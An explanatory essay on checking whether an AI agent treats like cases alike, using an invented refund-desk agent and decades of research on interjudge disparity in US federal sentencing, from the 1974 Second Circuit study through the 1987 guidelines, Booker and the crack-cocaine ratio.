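# Consistency across like cases as a check on AI agent decisions

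## Why check whether an AI agent treats like cases alike?

A consistency check tests whether decisions on like cases match, and running it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Like cases are the same in every respect that ought to affect the decision. In law, people have long compared how different judges treat similar offenders. The check applies just as well to an AI agent, a language-model system that makes decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf.

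An online shop might use an AI agent to decide 5,000 refund requests a week. Under the shop's written policy, customers can get a refund on any unused item they return within 30 days of delivery. A discretionary clause also allows the agent to refund later returns if the customer had a good reason for the delay. Dana and Omar buy the same $60 kettle and ask to return it, unused, on day 34. Both explain that they were in hospital when the deadline passed. The agent refunds Dana but not Omar. The only difference between their requests is that Dana wrote three short sentences and Omar wrote a long, irritated paragraph.

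The shop is invented, but companies now sell and use agents of this kind. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes new features that Amazon Web Services announced for its customer-service product on 30 November 2026. The agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived and issues the refund. It brings in a person only if the sum exceeds a limit set by the company or the case needs human judgment. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) reports that AI resolved about 40% of the rental company's customer support issues without a person in the third quarter of 2026. Agents that run errands for consumers are much further behind. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber counted four rides booked by outside agents in one week. For now, the more pressing case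 is a company's agent making decisions about that company's customers.

### What an overseer can see

Suppose a manager at the shop wants to know whether the agent decides well. To check one decision, she has to read the messages, look up the order and weigh the excuse against the policy, which is the work the shop bought the agent to avoid. At six minutes a request, checking every decision from one week would take 500 hours, or a full week's work for twelve or thirteen people. She can check a sample instead, and probably should. But she may not know the right answer to a request like Omar's, because the policy asks for a good reason without defining one.

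Mistakes matter more when an AI agent acts on its own than when a person approves its drafts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an unattended customer-service agent's failures reach the customer directly. In their simulated customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across all the models.

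The manager can see that Dana and Omar got opposite answers without settling what counts as a good reason. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this kind of comparison. The method starts from ground truth, meaning the correct decision where there is one, whether or not anyone knows it. The tester then looks for a relation between cases that guarantees some relation between their correct answers. At the refund desk, if two requests are alike in everything that matters, their correct answers must be the same. If the agent answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which.

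The check also works on cases that differ, as long as we know how their outcomes should relate. A customer with Dana's excuse who returns the kettle on day 32 has a slightly better case than Dana, so that customer should not do worse. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, broke this kind of rule: it sometimes became more likely to grant a suspect bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

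Their chess experiment is the clearer demonstration, because no human can grade the program they tested, Leela Chess Zero. It plays far above human level and scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position cannot change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores across the rotations and reflections. The scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions. Large errors were rare, but the check found them without anyone needing to know the correct scores.

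Unlike a chess position, a request under a discretionary clause may not have one true value, and this affects what the manager can conclude from a mismatch.

### Disparity, inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Suppose the shop runs two agents on different models and assigns late-return requests to them at random. Agent A grants 50% of its requests and agent B grants 70%. Because the assignment is random, any gap beyond what chance would produce comes from the agents. This variation in outcomes, which comes from who decides the case rather than from the case itself, is called disparity. Researchers have studied it in criminal sentencing for decades.

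Disparity can be zero even when two agents would decide the same customer's case differently. If both agents granted half of all late returns, they might be granting the same half, opposite halves, or choosing at random. The number that matters to Omar is the inconsistency rate, the probability that two deciders would reach different outcomes in a randomly chosen case. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the law professor Joshua Fischman used grant rates to derive bounds on this probability. If the rates are *p* and *q*, the inconsistency rate is at least the gap between *p* and *q*, and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

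For the shop, this means the two agents disagree on somewhere between 20% and 80% of requests. Agent B grants 20 more requests in every hundred than agent A, so B must grant at least 20 that A refuses. A refuses 50 and B refuses 30, so they disagree on at most 80, which happens if they never refuse the same request. The range is often this wide. Fischman's example uses two US Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who cast 29% and 62% of their votes in the liberal direction over a decade. Based on those two figures alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases.

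The error rate is the share of cases in which the decision goes against what the rules require. Unlike disparity and the inconsistency rate, it depends on what the policy requires. If the agent refuses a refund for an unused kettle on day 12, that is an error, because the policy promises one. Late returns are harder to judge. Some excuses clearly satisfy or clearly fail the clause, but for those in between, the agent may decide either way without breaking the policy. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the rules require no single outcome.

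If a hospital stay is plainly a good reason, refusing Omar was an error. If the clause leaves the matter open, the agent broke no rule, but Omar still lost $60 that someone in his position received. Some legal theorists consider such unequal treatment an injustice in itself. Others, as Fischman notes, regard it only as evidence that one of the two people got a wrong decision. Either way, the manager has a practical reason to care, because customers cannot predict how a policy will apply to them if the result depends on which agent handles the request.

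Indeterminacy also limits how much error a disagreement can prove. The two agents disagree on at least 20 late returns in every hundred. If the policy leaves only 5 in a hundred open, then one of the agents must be wrong in at least 15 others. Each agent handles half the requests, so the shop's error rate on late returns is at least 7.5%. If the policy leaves 20 or more open, the same grant rates are compatible with no errors. Fischman plots this trade-off as a curve showing the lowest possible error rate for each assumed level of indeterminacy. The decisions alone don't determine which point on the curve is correct, so someone has to read the policy and judge how much freedom it allows.

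### Three kinds of noise

A manager who finds inconsistency will want to know its source. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the 2021 book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. In one of the book's examples, as the Institute of Coaching describes it, a company resolves a customer's complaint differently depending on who answers the phone, a situation close to the refund desk's. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, and all three appear in these invented decisions on five late returns.

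| Reason for the late return | Agent A, Monday | Agent A, Friday | Agent B, Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | Refund | Refuse | Refund |
| Parcel sat with a neighbour | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Gift, opened late | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Away for work | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Forgot, but a customer for ten years | Refund | Refund | Refuse |

Level noise is a difference in average severity. On Monday agent B pays four of the five customers and agent A pays two, so B is more lenient. Pattern noise is a difference in how deciders respond to particular cases, beyond the difference in their averages. Agent A is stricter in general, yet it pays the forgetful customer of ten years, whom agent B turns away. Occasion noise is variation within one decider, as when agent A accepts the hospital stay on Monday and rejects it on Friday. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business,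 gives the human equivalent of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

People tend to underestimate this noise. At one insurance company that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the variation between underwriters was five times what executives had expected. They add that pattern noise is the largest of the three kinds in many settings. It is also hard for the manager to spot from summary figures. Level noise appears in the grant rates that any dashboard reports, but to see pattern noise she has to give the same requests to both agents, and to see occasion noise she has to give the same request to one agent twice.

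### How agents differ from judges

Putting the same case to a court twice is nearly impossible. In most courts, one judge decides a case once and nobody sees how a colleague would have decided it, so Fischman has to work with ranges. If the same judge did hear the case again, she would probably remember her first answer. But the shop can give its agent Omar's request fifty times, each time with no record of the earlier runs. If the agent grants the refund in 40 runs and refuses it in 10, any two runs disagree about a third of the time. This is the manager's measure of the inconsistency rate for that request, with each run treated as a separate decider.

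Language-model agents can produce different results when given the same task more than once. Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs, but that is true of a fixed scoring formula, not of these agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on customer-service tasks that included refunds, running each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. On their scale, an agent scores 1 for a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Outcome consistency was low for every model. More capable models were not reliably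 more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Their score compares successes and failures, so it requires an answer key. The manager has no answer key, but she can compare the agent's decisions to refund or refuse.

Wording is another source of variation, and it may be why Omar and Dana got different decisions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested language models as judges that choose between two answers, and changed only the surface style of the text. Informal phrasing changed about 12% of the verdicts from one of Meta's Llama models and about 2% of those from the GPT model tested. Newer and larger models tended to change their verdicts less often. If the 2% rate carried over to refunds, it would affect 100 requests a week at the shop.

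The other difference between judges and agents makes mistakes harder for the manager to find. Two judges have separate training and blind spots, so one will sometimes get right what the other gets wrong, but a thousand copies of one agent are the same model with the same instructions. If the agent counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, every copy will refuse customers whose parcels came late, and every rerun will repeat the refusal. This is a shared error, a mistake that two runs, models or deciders both make, so comparing them does not reveal it.

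Checking one model against another helps only if their faults differ. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight specialised decision models for a dozen biases, and all eight changed verdicts when the sentiment of the text changed. The seven general-purpose models it tested did the same. Beyond the changes expected by chance, the rate ran from 17 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 38 in 100 for the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. A manager therefore cannot assume that two models' mistakes are independent, although models with a common weakness will not always make the same mistake in the same case.

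What she can learn from Dana and Omar depends on three questions. The first is what counts as alike, since no two customers send the same message and someone has to decide which differences matter. The second is what a match or mismatch shows about the agent's decisions, since two matching answers can both be wrong. The third is how past decisions affect later ones. If the agent looks up its answer to Dana before it answers Omar, the two answers are more likely to agree. But if the answer to Dana was a mistake, the agent will repeat it for everyone who resembles her, unless it can do what courts do and decline to follow an earlier decision when the new case differs in a relevant way.

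## Did sentencing guidelines reduce disparity between judges?

Nobody can look up the correct sentence for a bank robbery. For more than fifty years, American judges, legislators and statisticians have asked whether another judge would have decided the same case differently, much as the refund manager can ask about Dana and Omar. In 1987 the US government tried to reduce these differences by giving federal judges detailed rules. Sentencing has therefore been a long test of both the consistency check and the most obvious remedy for the disparity it finds.

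### Identical files, different sentences

Until 1987 a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum. The judge did not have to say which facts had counted, and higher courts did not review sentences within the statute. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, called this power "terrifying and intolerable" in a 1973 book. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) recounts one of his examples, in which some judges gave draft evaders the maximum while others gave almost no prison time to those who had broken the law on principle. Frankel added that his argument did not depend on which judges were right.

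Frankel then helped to organise a test in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published the results in 1974. Fifty trial judges received identical files on twenty real defendants and sentenced each one on paper. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose 3 years. The spread ran through the whole range of sentences and was not due to a few eccentric judges. Experience did not seem to reduce it, as judges with more years on the bench gave sentences no closer to those of their colleagues. The same was true of judges from a district where three of them would confer before one passed sentence.

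Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, point out that most of the fifty judges in the same study were about equally severe on average. The judges disagreed about which defendants deserved harsher sentences, and over twenty files those disagreements largely cancelled out. This pattern noise matters more to anyone comparing deciders than the study's better-known finding, and the manager would miss it if she looked only at her agents' grant rates. Brian Forst and Charles Wellford later gave hypothetical cases to 264 federal judges. A judge's general severity explained 21% of the variation in prison terms, and judges' differing reactions to particular kinds of case explained more.

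Critics reasonably objected that the judges were responding to files rather than sentencing real defendants. The Second Circuit judges received their packets by post over six weeks and mailed back their answers. They heard no lawyers and saw no offender, and a careless answer sent nobody to prison. The organisers also left parole out of the instructions. In the 1970s a parole board decided when a prisoner went home, often after a third or two thirds of the sentence. Two judges who both wanted a man to serve three years might therefore write down four and a half years and nine, depending on when they expected him to be released. One scholar who helped to reanalyse the data, whom Anderson and colleagues quote, concluded that much of the apparent difference between judges came from such guesses about time served.

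The objection is weaker against tests of an AI agent. A copy of Omar's request is the same text the agent would receive from Omar, as long as the copy comes with the order history and anything else the agent would look up.

### Comparing judges who draw their cases by lot

Researchers can try to compare real sentences by matching similar cases. The US Sentencing Commission, the agency that wrote the 1987 rules, did this in a 1991 evaluation. It grouped offenders by the features its rules treat as relevant and compared the spread of sentences before and after the rules took effect. Among unarmed bank robbers with earlier convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile sentences shrank from 138 months to 26. Anderson and colleagues objected that the Commission had used its own new rules to define which cases were alike, so the result mostly confirmed that judges were now following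 those rules.

Researchers can avoid the matching problem in many federal courthouses, where clerks assign cases to judges at random to stop lawyers from seeking out a friendly judge. Some clerks have drawn names from a shuffled deck of cards or a spinning hopper, and many switched to software in the 1990s.

Cases are assigned by random draw, so no judge systematically gets worse offenders than another in the same courthouse. One judge may get a few more armed robbers by chance, but such differences tend to even out over hundreds of cases. The judges' caseloads are therefore comparable on average, even if no two cases match. If one judge's average sentence is still well above another's, the difference comes from the judges.

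Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two imaginary judges. Judge Harsh gives a fraudster 11 months and a violent offender 63, while Judge Lenient gives 9 and 57. If each judge hears equal numbers of both crimes, Harsh averages 37 months and Lenient 33, a gap of 4 months, or about 11% of the overall average of 35. The gap is 20% of the average sentence for fraud and 10% for violence. The combined figure is closer to the one for violence because longer sentences contribute more to the average.

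In the real data, the researchers counted every case assigned to each judge and entered acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because the clerk assigns cases before their outcomes are known. They compared each judge only with others in the same courthouse, because the mix of crimes differs between courthouses.

Chance differences between judges never even out completely, and they can be large. In 1986–87, the raw average sentences of two judges in the same courthouse differed by about 31% of the mean sentence. Anderson and colleagues then ran a simulation that randomly reassigned each courthouse's sentences among its judges, so that any difference between judges was due to chance. The averages still differed by about 24%. Real and chance differences don't simply add up, so subtracting 24 from 31 doesn't give the real gap. Using a statistical model that separates the two, the researchers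 estimated the real gap at 17%.

The manager needs to make the same correction. If she sends 100 late returns to each of two identical agents that grant 60% of such requests, their grant rates will differ by five or six percentage points on average by chance alone.

The method also misses a good deal of disparity, because equal averages can hide opposite decisions, as with the refund agents' grant rates. If one judge gives drug dealers five years and fraudsters one, and a colleague does the reverse, both average three years over equal numbers of each crime, and the comparison shows no disparity. For this reason, Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg".

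Judges' average sentences can also hide differences caused by prosecutors. Suppose two robbers both carried guns, but one prosecutor charges the gun and the other doesn't. The robbers will get very different sentences, but if every judge hears cases from both prosecutors, the difference won't show up in the judges' averages.

### A grid of 258 boxes

By the early 1980s, liberal and conservative politicians both wanted to limit judges' discretion. Liberals objected to unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought many judges were too soft. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The act abolished parole and created the Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines bound judges for crimes committed after 1 November 1987.

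The guidelines centre on a grid of 258 boxes, with 43 rows for levels of seriousness and 6 columns for categories of criminal history. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) explains how a judge finds the right box. Each crime has a starting level, such as 4 for trespass or 32 for kidnapping. The judge adds levels for features such as a gun or a large financial loss, and subtracts some if, for example, the offender accepts responsibility. The judge then finds the column by adding up points for earlier convictions, such as three for each past prison sentence of more than 13 months. The box where the row and column meet gives a range of months. By law, the top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater, so a range that starts at 100 months can go no higher than 125.

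A judge could leave the range for only two reasons. One was a motion from the prosecutor saying that the defendant had given substantial help in prosecuting someone else. The other was an unusual feature of the case that the Commission had not adequately considered. The judge had to name that feature on the record, and either side could appeal a departure that went against it. The Commission expected judges to find such features rarely. According to Anderson and colleagues, in the mid-1990s judges departed for unusual features in 10–12% of cases and for help to prosecutors in nearly 20%.

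If two judges agree on every fact that matters and neither departs from the guidelines, their longer sentences will differ by no more than about a quarter. But they first have to agree on which box of the sentencing grid applies, and some of the rules for choosing it are vague. The guidelines distinguish, for instance, between a "minor" role in a crime and a "minimal" one. Hofer and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which 46 probation officers, who do these calculations for judges, read the same account of a drug conspiracy with four defendants. For the least important defendant, their answers ranged from one year in prison to five. The Commission rewrote the rule in question later that year.

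A company that writes a longer refund policy should expect something similar. If the policy excuses late returns for a "serious" illness, two agents can follow it exactly and still disagree about Omar's case.

### Did the gap between judges shrink?

Anderson and colleagues had 77,201 cases from 26 courthouses, covering July 1981 to the end of 1993. For each courthouse, they checked whether drug, fraud, violent and other cases were spread among the judges as evenly as random assignment would produce. They dropped 23 courthouses that failed this test, including all four where court staff had reported that assignment was not random.

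The expected gap between two typical judges in the same courthouse fell from about 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87, just before the guidelines, to about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35. The fall is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The arrival of new judges did not produce it either. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges from one period to the next, they found a drop from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%.

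How much of this the guidelines caused is harder to determine. In 1986 Congress also passed mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which restrict judges more crudely by setting a floor. Disparity fell most steeply between 1986–87 and 1988–89, yet about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not come under the guidelines because of delays and constitutional challenges. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the minimums contributed substantially. In their most cautious comparison, which follows the same judges and skips the transitional year of 1988, the gap shrinks by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

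The guidelines may have reduced differences in the sentences judges announced more than differences in time served. Before 1987 the parole board had its own grid, which may already have evened out the time prisoners served under uneven sentences. In the Commission's 1991 evaluation, the spread of announced sentences shrank in all eight matched groups, but the reduction in the spread of expected time behind bars was statistically significant in only three.

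Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Commission, waited until the new system had settled, then compared offenders sentenced in 1984–85 with offenders sentenced in 1994–95. They estimated how much of the variation in sentences was associated with the judge after accounting for offence type and criminal record. They then converted this share into the number of months by which a sentence typically rose or fell depending on the judge.

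| Effect of the judge | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Same judges in nine cities, share of variation | 2.32% | 1.24% |
| Same judges in nine cities, months | 7.87 | 7.61 |
| All judges in 41 cities, share of variation | 2.40% | 1.64% |
| All judges in 41 cities, months | 8.89 | 9.69 |

As a share of the variation in sentences, the judge's influence fell by almost half in the nine cities and by about a third in the 41. Measured in months, it barely changed in the nine cities and rose in the 41. The share fell mainly because variation from other sources grew. The figures for the nine cities imply that the standard deviation of all sentences rose from about 52 months to about 68.

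Measuring disparity as a share makes some sense, because if Congress doubled every sentence, the gaps between judges in months would double even if the judges disagreed exactly as before. But the gap in months is what matters to prisoners, and Hofer and colleagues found little improvement in it. They claim only "modest" success for the guidelines, which seems about right.

The choice of measure can reverse the answer. The economist Joel Waldfogel compared judges in three cities before the guidelines and in their first years, using each judge's average distance in months from the courthouse mean. Disparity roughly doubled in New Haven and Manhattan and stayed about the same in San Francisco. Hofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own data and reached the same conclusion using Waldfogel's measure, but disparity fell in all three cities when they used the share of variation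 instead.

An overall figure can also obscure increases for some offences and decreases for others. Between the two periods, the judge's share of variation fell from 7.5% to 4.6% in drug cases, but rose from 5.9% to 10.4% in immigration cases and from 15.8% to 18.9% in robbery cases. Some of this may be noise, because the measured share is never zero, even when all judges sentence the same way, and it is larger when each judge has few cases. In firearms cases in 1984–85, for example, the judge seemed to account for 18% of the variation, but this was not statistically significant.

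The share of the variation explained by the city where a court sat also grew, from 1.8% to 5.6%, mostly in drug cases. Cases are not assigned to cities at random, so the increase could reflect different crimes in different places. Hofer and colleagues thought it at least as likely that each city's prosecutors and judges had found their own ways around drug sentences they considered too long.

### What happened when the rules stopped binding

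In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they made judges raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines but made them advisory, so a judge must still work out the range but may sentence outside it. Three decisions in 2007 loosened the system further. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable (*Rita*), but they may not presume that a sentence outside it is unreasonable, and they must defer to the trial judge (*Gall*). A judge may also leave the range simply because she disagrees with the Commission's policy (*Kimbrough*).

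The 1987 guidelines and the mandatory minimums arrived almost together, so their effects were hard to separate. *Booker* loosened the guidelines but left the minimums in force, which makes its effects in one way easier to isolate. New minimums are not the obvious explanation for any rise in disparity afterwards, although prosecutors might have changed how they used the old ones.

*Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) was the first national study of whether judges' sentences diverged more after the guidelines became advisory. It used data on almost 400,000 defendants. The Sentencing Commission removes judges' names from the records it publishes, so Yang matched them with a second set that identified the judge, using details such as the month, the offence, the length of the sentence and the size of the fine. To check that cases had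 been assigned to judges at random, she tested whether judges in the same courthouse had received defendants of similar age, sex, race, schooling and number of dependants, and dropped courthouses where they had not.

Disparity between judges doubled, according to the 2013 version of Yang's study. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average received 2.6 extra months. After the 2007 decisions in *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh, and two judges picked at random would differ by about 3 months before *Booker* and 6 months after the 2007 decisions. These figures can't be compared directly with the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found for 1986–87, because Yang's data leave out acquittals and dismissals.

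Female judges and judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to use the new freedom to sentence below the range. Judges appointed after *Booker* left the range more often than colleagues who had worked under the mandatory rules, and Yang suggests that these newer judges are less anchored to the guidelines. If so, some of the old consistency came from habit, which persisted after the guidelines stopped being mandatory and faded as new judges were appointed.

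Ryan Scott had already found a stronger version of the same pattern in Boston. As Yang summarises his study, it covered 2,262 cases from ten judges who served throughout 2001–2008. The judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, lenient and harsh judges ended up more than two years apart on average. Some judges still went below the range about 16% of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%. Boston is not representative of the country, however, because disparity grew more there than in the average courthouse.

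The Sentencing Commission concluded in 2012, on weaker evidence, that outcomes increasingly depended on the judge. It compared judges across whole districts, including some that do not assign cases at random, and Yang objects that it did not account for differences in their caseloads. For a later report, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges only with others in the same city, because random assignment generally gives such judges a similar mix of offences and offenders. The report covered 30 cities from fiscal year 2005 to 2017.

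Yang's result is also uncertain because *Booker* applied to every federal judge at once. No courts remained under the old rules for comparison, so other changes in those years could have played a part. Comparisons of sentences before and after the guidelines took effect in 1987 have the same weakness. But disparity fell when the rules became binding and rose when they stopped being binding. The two results are more persuasive together than either is alone, because a rival explanation would have to account for both. Guidelines probably brought judges' average sentences closer together, by weeks or a few months for most defendants.

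### Why some studies found no change

Other researchers found no significant change in racial disparity after *Booker*, at least in the length of prison terms. But racial disparity can change independently of disparity between judges. If every judge in a courthouse added the same six months to the sentences of Black defendants, the judges' averages would still match, and comparing them would not reveal the racial disparity.

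Many studies of racial disparity compare defendants who have the same guideline range, or "presumptive sentence". *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) points out that prosecutors help determine that range by choosing charges, negotiating plea bargains and deciding which facts go before the judge. If prosecutors treat two groups differently at that stage, a study that holds the range constant does not measure the resulting disparity.

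Assigning cases to judges by lottery avoids this problem because it makes their caseloads comparable, so researchers do not have to hold anything constant. But the caseloads are comparable only at the moment of assignment. Prosecutors can file a new indictment after they learn which judge has the case, and the new charges may carry a mandatory minimum. Yang found signs that they do this selectively, depending on the judge. When she left out cases with a mandatory minimum, her measures of disparity fell by almost half. Some of the apparent disagreement between judges may therefore come from prosecutors reacting to them.

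The same thing could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the shop assigns requests to its two agents at random, and regular customers discover that agent B is generous. Some of them will close the chat whenever they get agent A and try again. The agents' caseloads are then no longer comparable, so the gap between their grant rates reflects the customers' behaviour as well as the agents'. The manager can avoid this by counting each request under the agent that first received it, even if the customer abandoned it.

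## What did uniform sentencing get wrong?

Judges who agree with one another can all be too harsh. The comparisons of judges' average sentences measured how much the judges differed, but not whether the sentences they converged on were fair. To assess fairness, someone has to decide which differences between offenders should change a sentence, and Congress left that open.

### Which differences are unwarranted?

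In the 1984 act, Congress told the Sentencing Commission to avoid "unwarranted" disparities among defendants with similar records and crimes. As Anderson and colleagues point out, neither the act nor its legislative history defines "unwarranted," although the Senate's report on the bill called it the key word.

Telling judges to treat like offenders alike doesn't help until someone decides what makes two offenders alike. In *Disparity*, Alschuler (2005) imagines a court that sets sentences by lottery. Everyone who draws the same number gets the same sentence, so in one sense the court is consistent. People would still call it arbitrary, because they don't think the number on a ticket should affect the sentence.

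The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, a chapter of its 2004 review of fifteen years under the guidelines, uses the purposes of punishment to decide which differences in sentences are warranted. If the purpose is to punish in proportion to the crime, the harm done and how much the offender is to blame are relevant. If the purpose is to protect the public, the risk of another crime is relevant too, and the guidelines estimate it from the offender's record. On this view, a difference in sentences is unwarranted if it comes from anything unrelated to a legitimate purpose.

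Judges can accept this definition and still disagree, because they rank the purposes differently. Suppose two men each steal $50,000, and one of them is a gambling addict who will probably steal again. A judge who thinks mainly about blame may see the cases as alike, while one who thinks about prevention sees a reason to keep the addict in prison longer. In Forst and Wellford's survey, judges who emphasised deterrence and keeping offenders off the streets gave sentences at least ten months longer on average than other judges.

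Anderson and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on this argument, so they separated three kinds of variation. When the same officials give different sentences, the variation is proportionality if relevant differences between offenders or crimes justify it, and disproportionality if they don't. They define disparity as the spread of sentences that one offender would receive from every possible combination of police officer, prosecutor, probation officer and judge.

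At the refund desk, if both agents refuse everyone who writes angrily, there is no disparity, but the refusals are disproportionate.

Researchers can measure disparity in this sense without a theory of punishment. But a bad rule causes no disparity if every judge applies it the same way. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines may have produced unwarranted uniformity, meaning the same outcome for cases that differ in ways that should matter.

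### When weight stands in for guilt

In 1992 the law professor Stephen Schulhofer argued that uniformity was a more serious problem than disparity in drug cases, and to a lesser extent in others. He thought some critics' statistics were too weak to support their belief that the guidelines had made disparity worse. He blamed the excessive uniformity on mandatory minimum sentences and on appeal courts that gave judges too little room to depart from the guideline range. He wanted to keep guidelines but let judges consider more about the offender.

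Drug sentences show what he meant. The guidelines set the starting level for a drug crime mainly by the weight of the drugs, which is easy to measure. Weight is a reasonable guide to the guilt of a wholesaler, who chooses how much to sell, but a poor one for a courier, who, as Alschuler points out, often doesn't know which drug she is carrying, let alone how much. A courier caught with two kilograms starts at the same level as the man who bought the drugs to sell. The judge can subtract levels for a minor role, but a mandatory minimum may cancel some or all of the reduction.

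Alschuler also describes a 49-year-old San Francisco dockworker with a steady job and no criminal record who drove a friend to a drug deal. The friend sold more than 50 grams of crack cocaine, so the judge had to send the dockworker to prison for ten years. The law set the same minimum for the driver as for the dealer. If the friend had sold 40 grams, the driver's minimum would have been five years for the same act. A rule based on the wrong feature can treat people alike when their conduct differs, and differently when their conduct is the same.

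The rule for LSD was even stranger, because courts weighed the drug together with the blotter paper, gelatin or sugar cubes in which dealers sold it. According to Alschuler, a dealer who used sugar cubes received a sentence three times as severe as one who sold the same quantity of LSD in blotter paper, and nineteen times as severe as one who sold it pure. The Supreme Court upheld this method in *Chapman v. United States* (1991). Alschuler remarks that researchers might have called the rule a great success, because offenders with equal total weights received more uniform sentences. The Commission later told judges to count doses instead, but the total weight still determined the mandatory minimum.

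### The case for crude rules

The obvious remedy of letting judges consider the whole person could bring back disparity, because that was one of the ways it arose before 1987. One judge might take pity on a courier with three children, while another might ignore the children. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, researchers could typically account for only 30–40% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines, compared with more than 80% by 2004. Some of the unexplained variation before the guidelines presumably came from careful individual judgment and some from whim or prejudice, but outsiders had no reliable way to tell which was which.

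Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in a death penalty case that "A step toward consistency is a step away from fairness." *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* (Grunwald, 2015) tested this claim with simulations. Grunwald began with equivalent cases that all had the same ideal sentence, and scattered the judges' sentences around it. He then added guidelines that narrowed the scatter but moved its centre away from the ideal. Under many plausible assumptions, sentences were closer to the ideal on average with the guidelines than without them.

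Suppose, for example, that a group of offenders all deserve 60 months, but judges give half of them 36 months and the other half 84. Every sentence is wrong by 24 months. A crude rule that gives everyone 80 months reduces the error to 20 months. If the rule gives everyone 90 months, the error rises to 30, and the offenders would have been better off with the judges. The spread in this example is realistic. The standard deviation of the judges' sentences is 40% of the average, and Grunwald puts the figure at 30–60% in the best experiments with identical files.

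Grunwald's result is a serious answer to critics of guidelines because he assumes, in their favour, that judges without guidelines are right on average. But an average error doesn't show which defendants the errors fall on. If a binding rule is too harsh on couriers, every courier gets too harsh a sentence, whereas when judges vary, each has some chance of getting a lenient judge. The argument also depends on the rule being only moderately wrong, and comparing judges can't show how wrong a rule is.

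### A hundred to one

Crack is a smokable form of cocaine that dealers make from powder cocaine. When Congress set mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, it treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder. The Commission then built the same ratio into the guidelines. Congress changed the thresholds for crack in 2010.

| Minimum sentence | Powder cocaine | Crack, 1986–2010 | Crack, from 2010 |
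|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 500 g | 5 g | 28 g |
| 10 years | 5,000 g | 50 g | 280 g |

*Fifteen Years of Guidelines Sentencing* (Hofer, Loeffler and colleagues, 2004), the Commission's full review, describes five grams of crack as what a heavy user might consume in a weekend. That amount sold for less than $1,000. In 2002 the average prison sentence was 119 months for crack and 78 months for powder cocaine, and 81% of the people sentenced for trafficking crack were Black.

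Congress believed crack was far more dangerous than powder cocaine, but the Commission examined the evidence and concluded that the difference in harm did not justify the difference in punishment. Crack is more addictive because people smoke it, and smoked powder is just as addictive. Crack also does no more damage than powder to a child exposed before birth. Congress had meant the five- and ten-year minimums for serious traffickers, but dealers usually turn powder into crack at the bottom of the supply chain, with baking soda and a kitchen stove, so the crack penalties fell mostly on street dealers.

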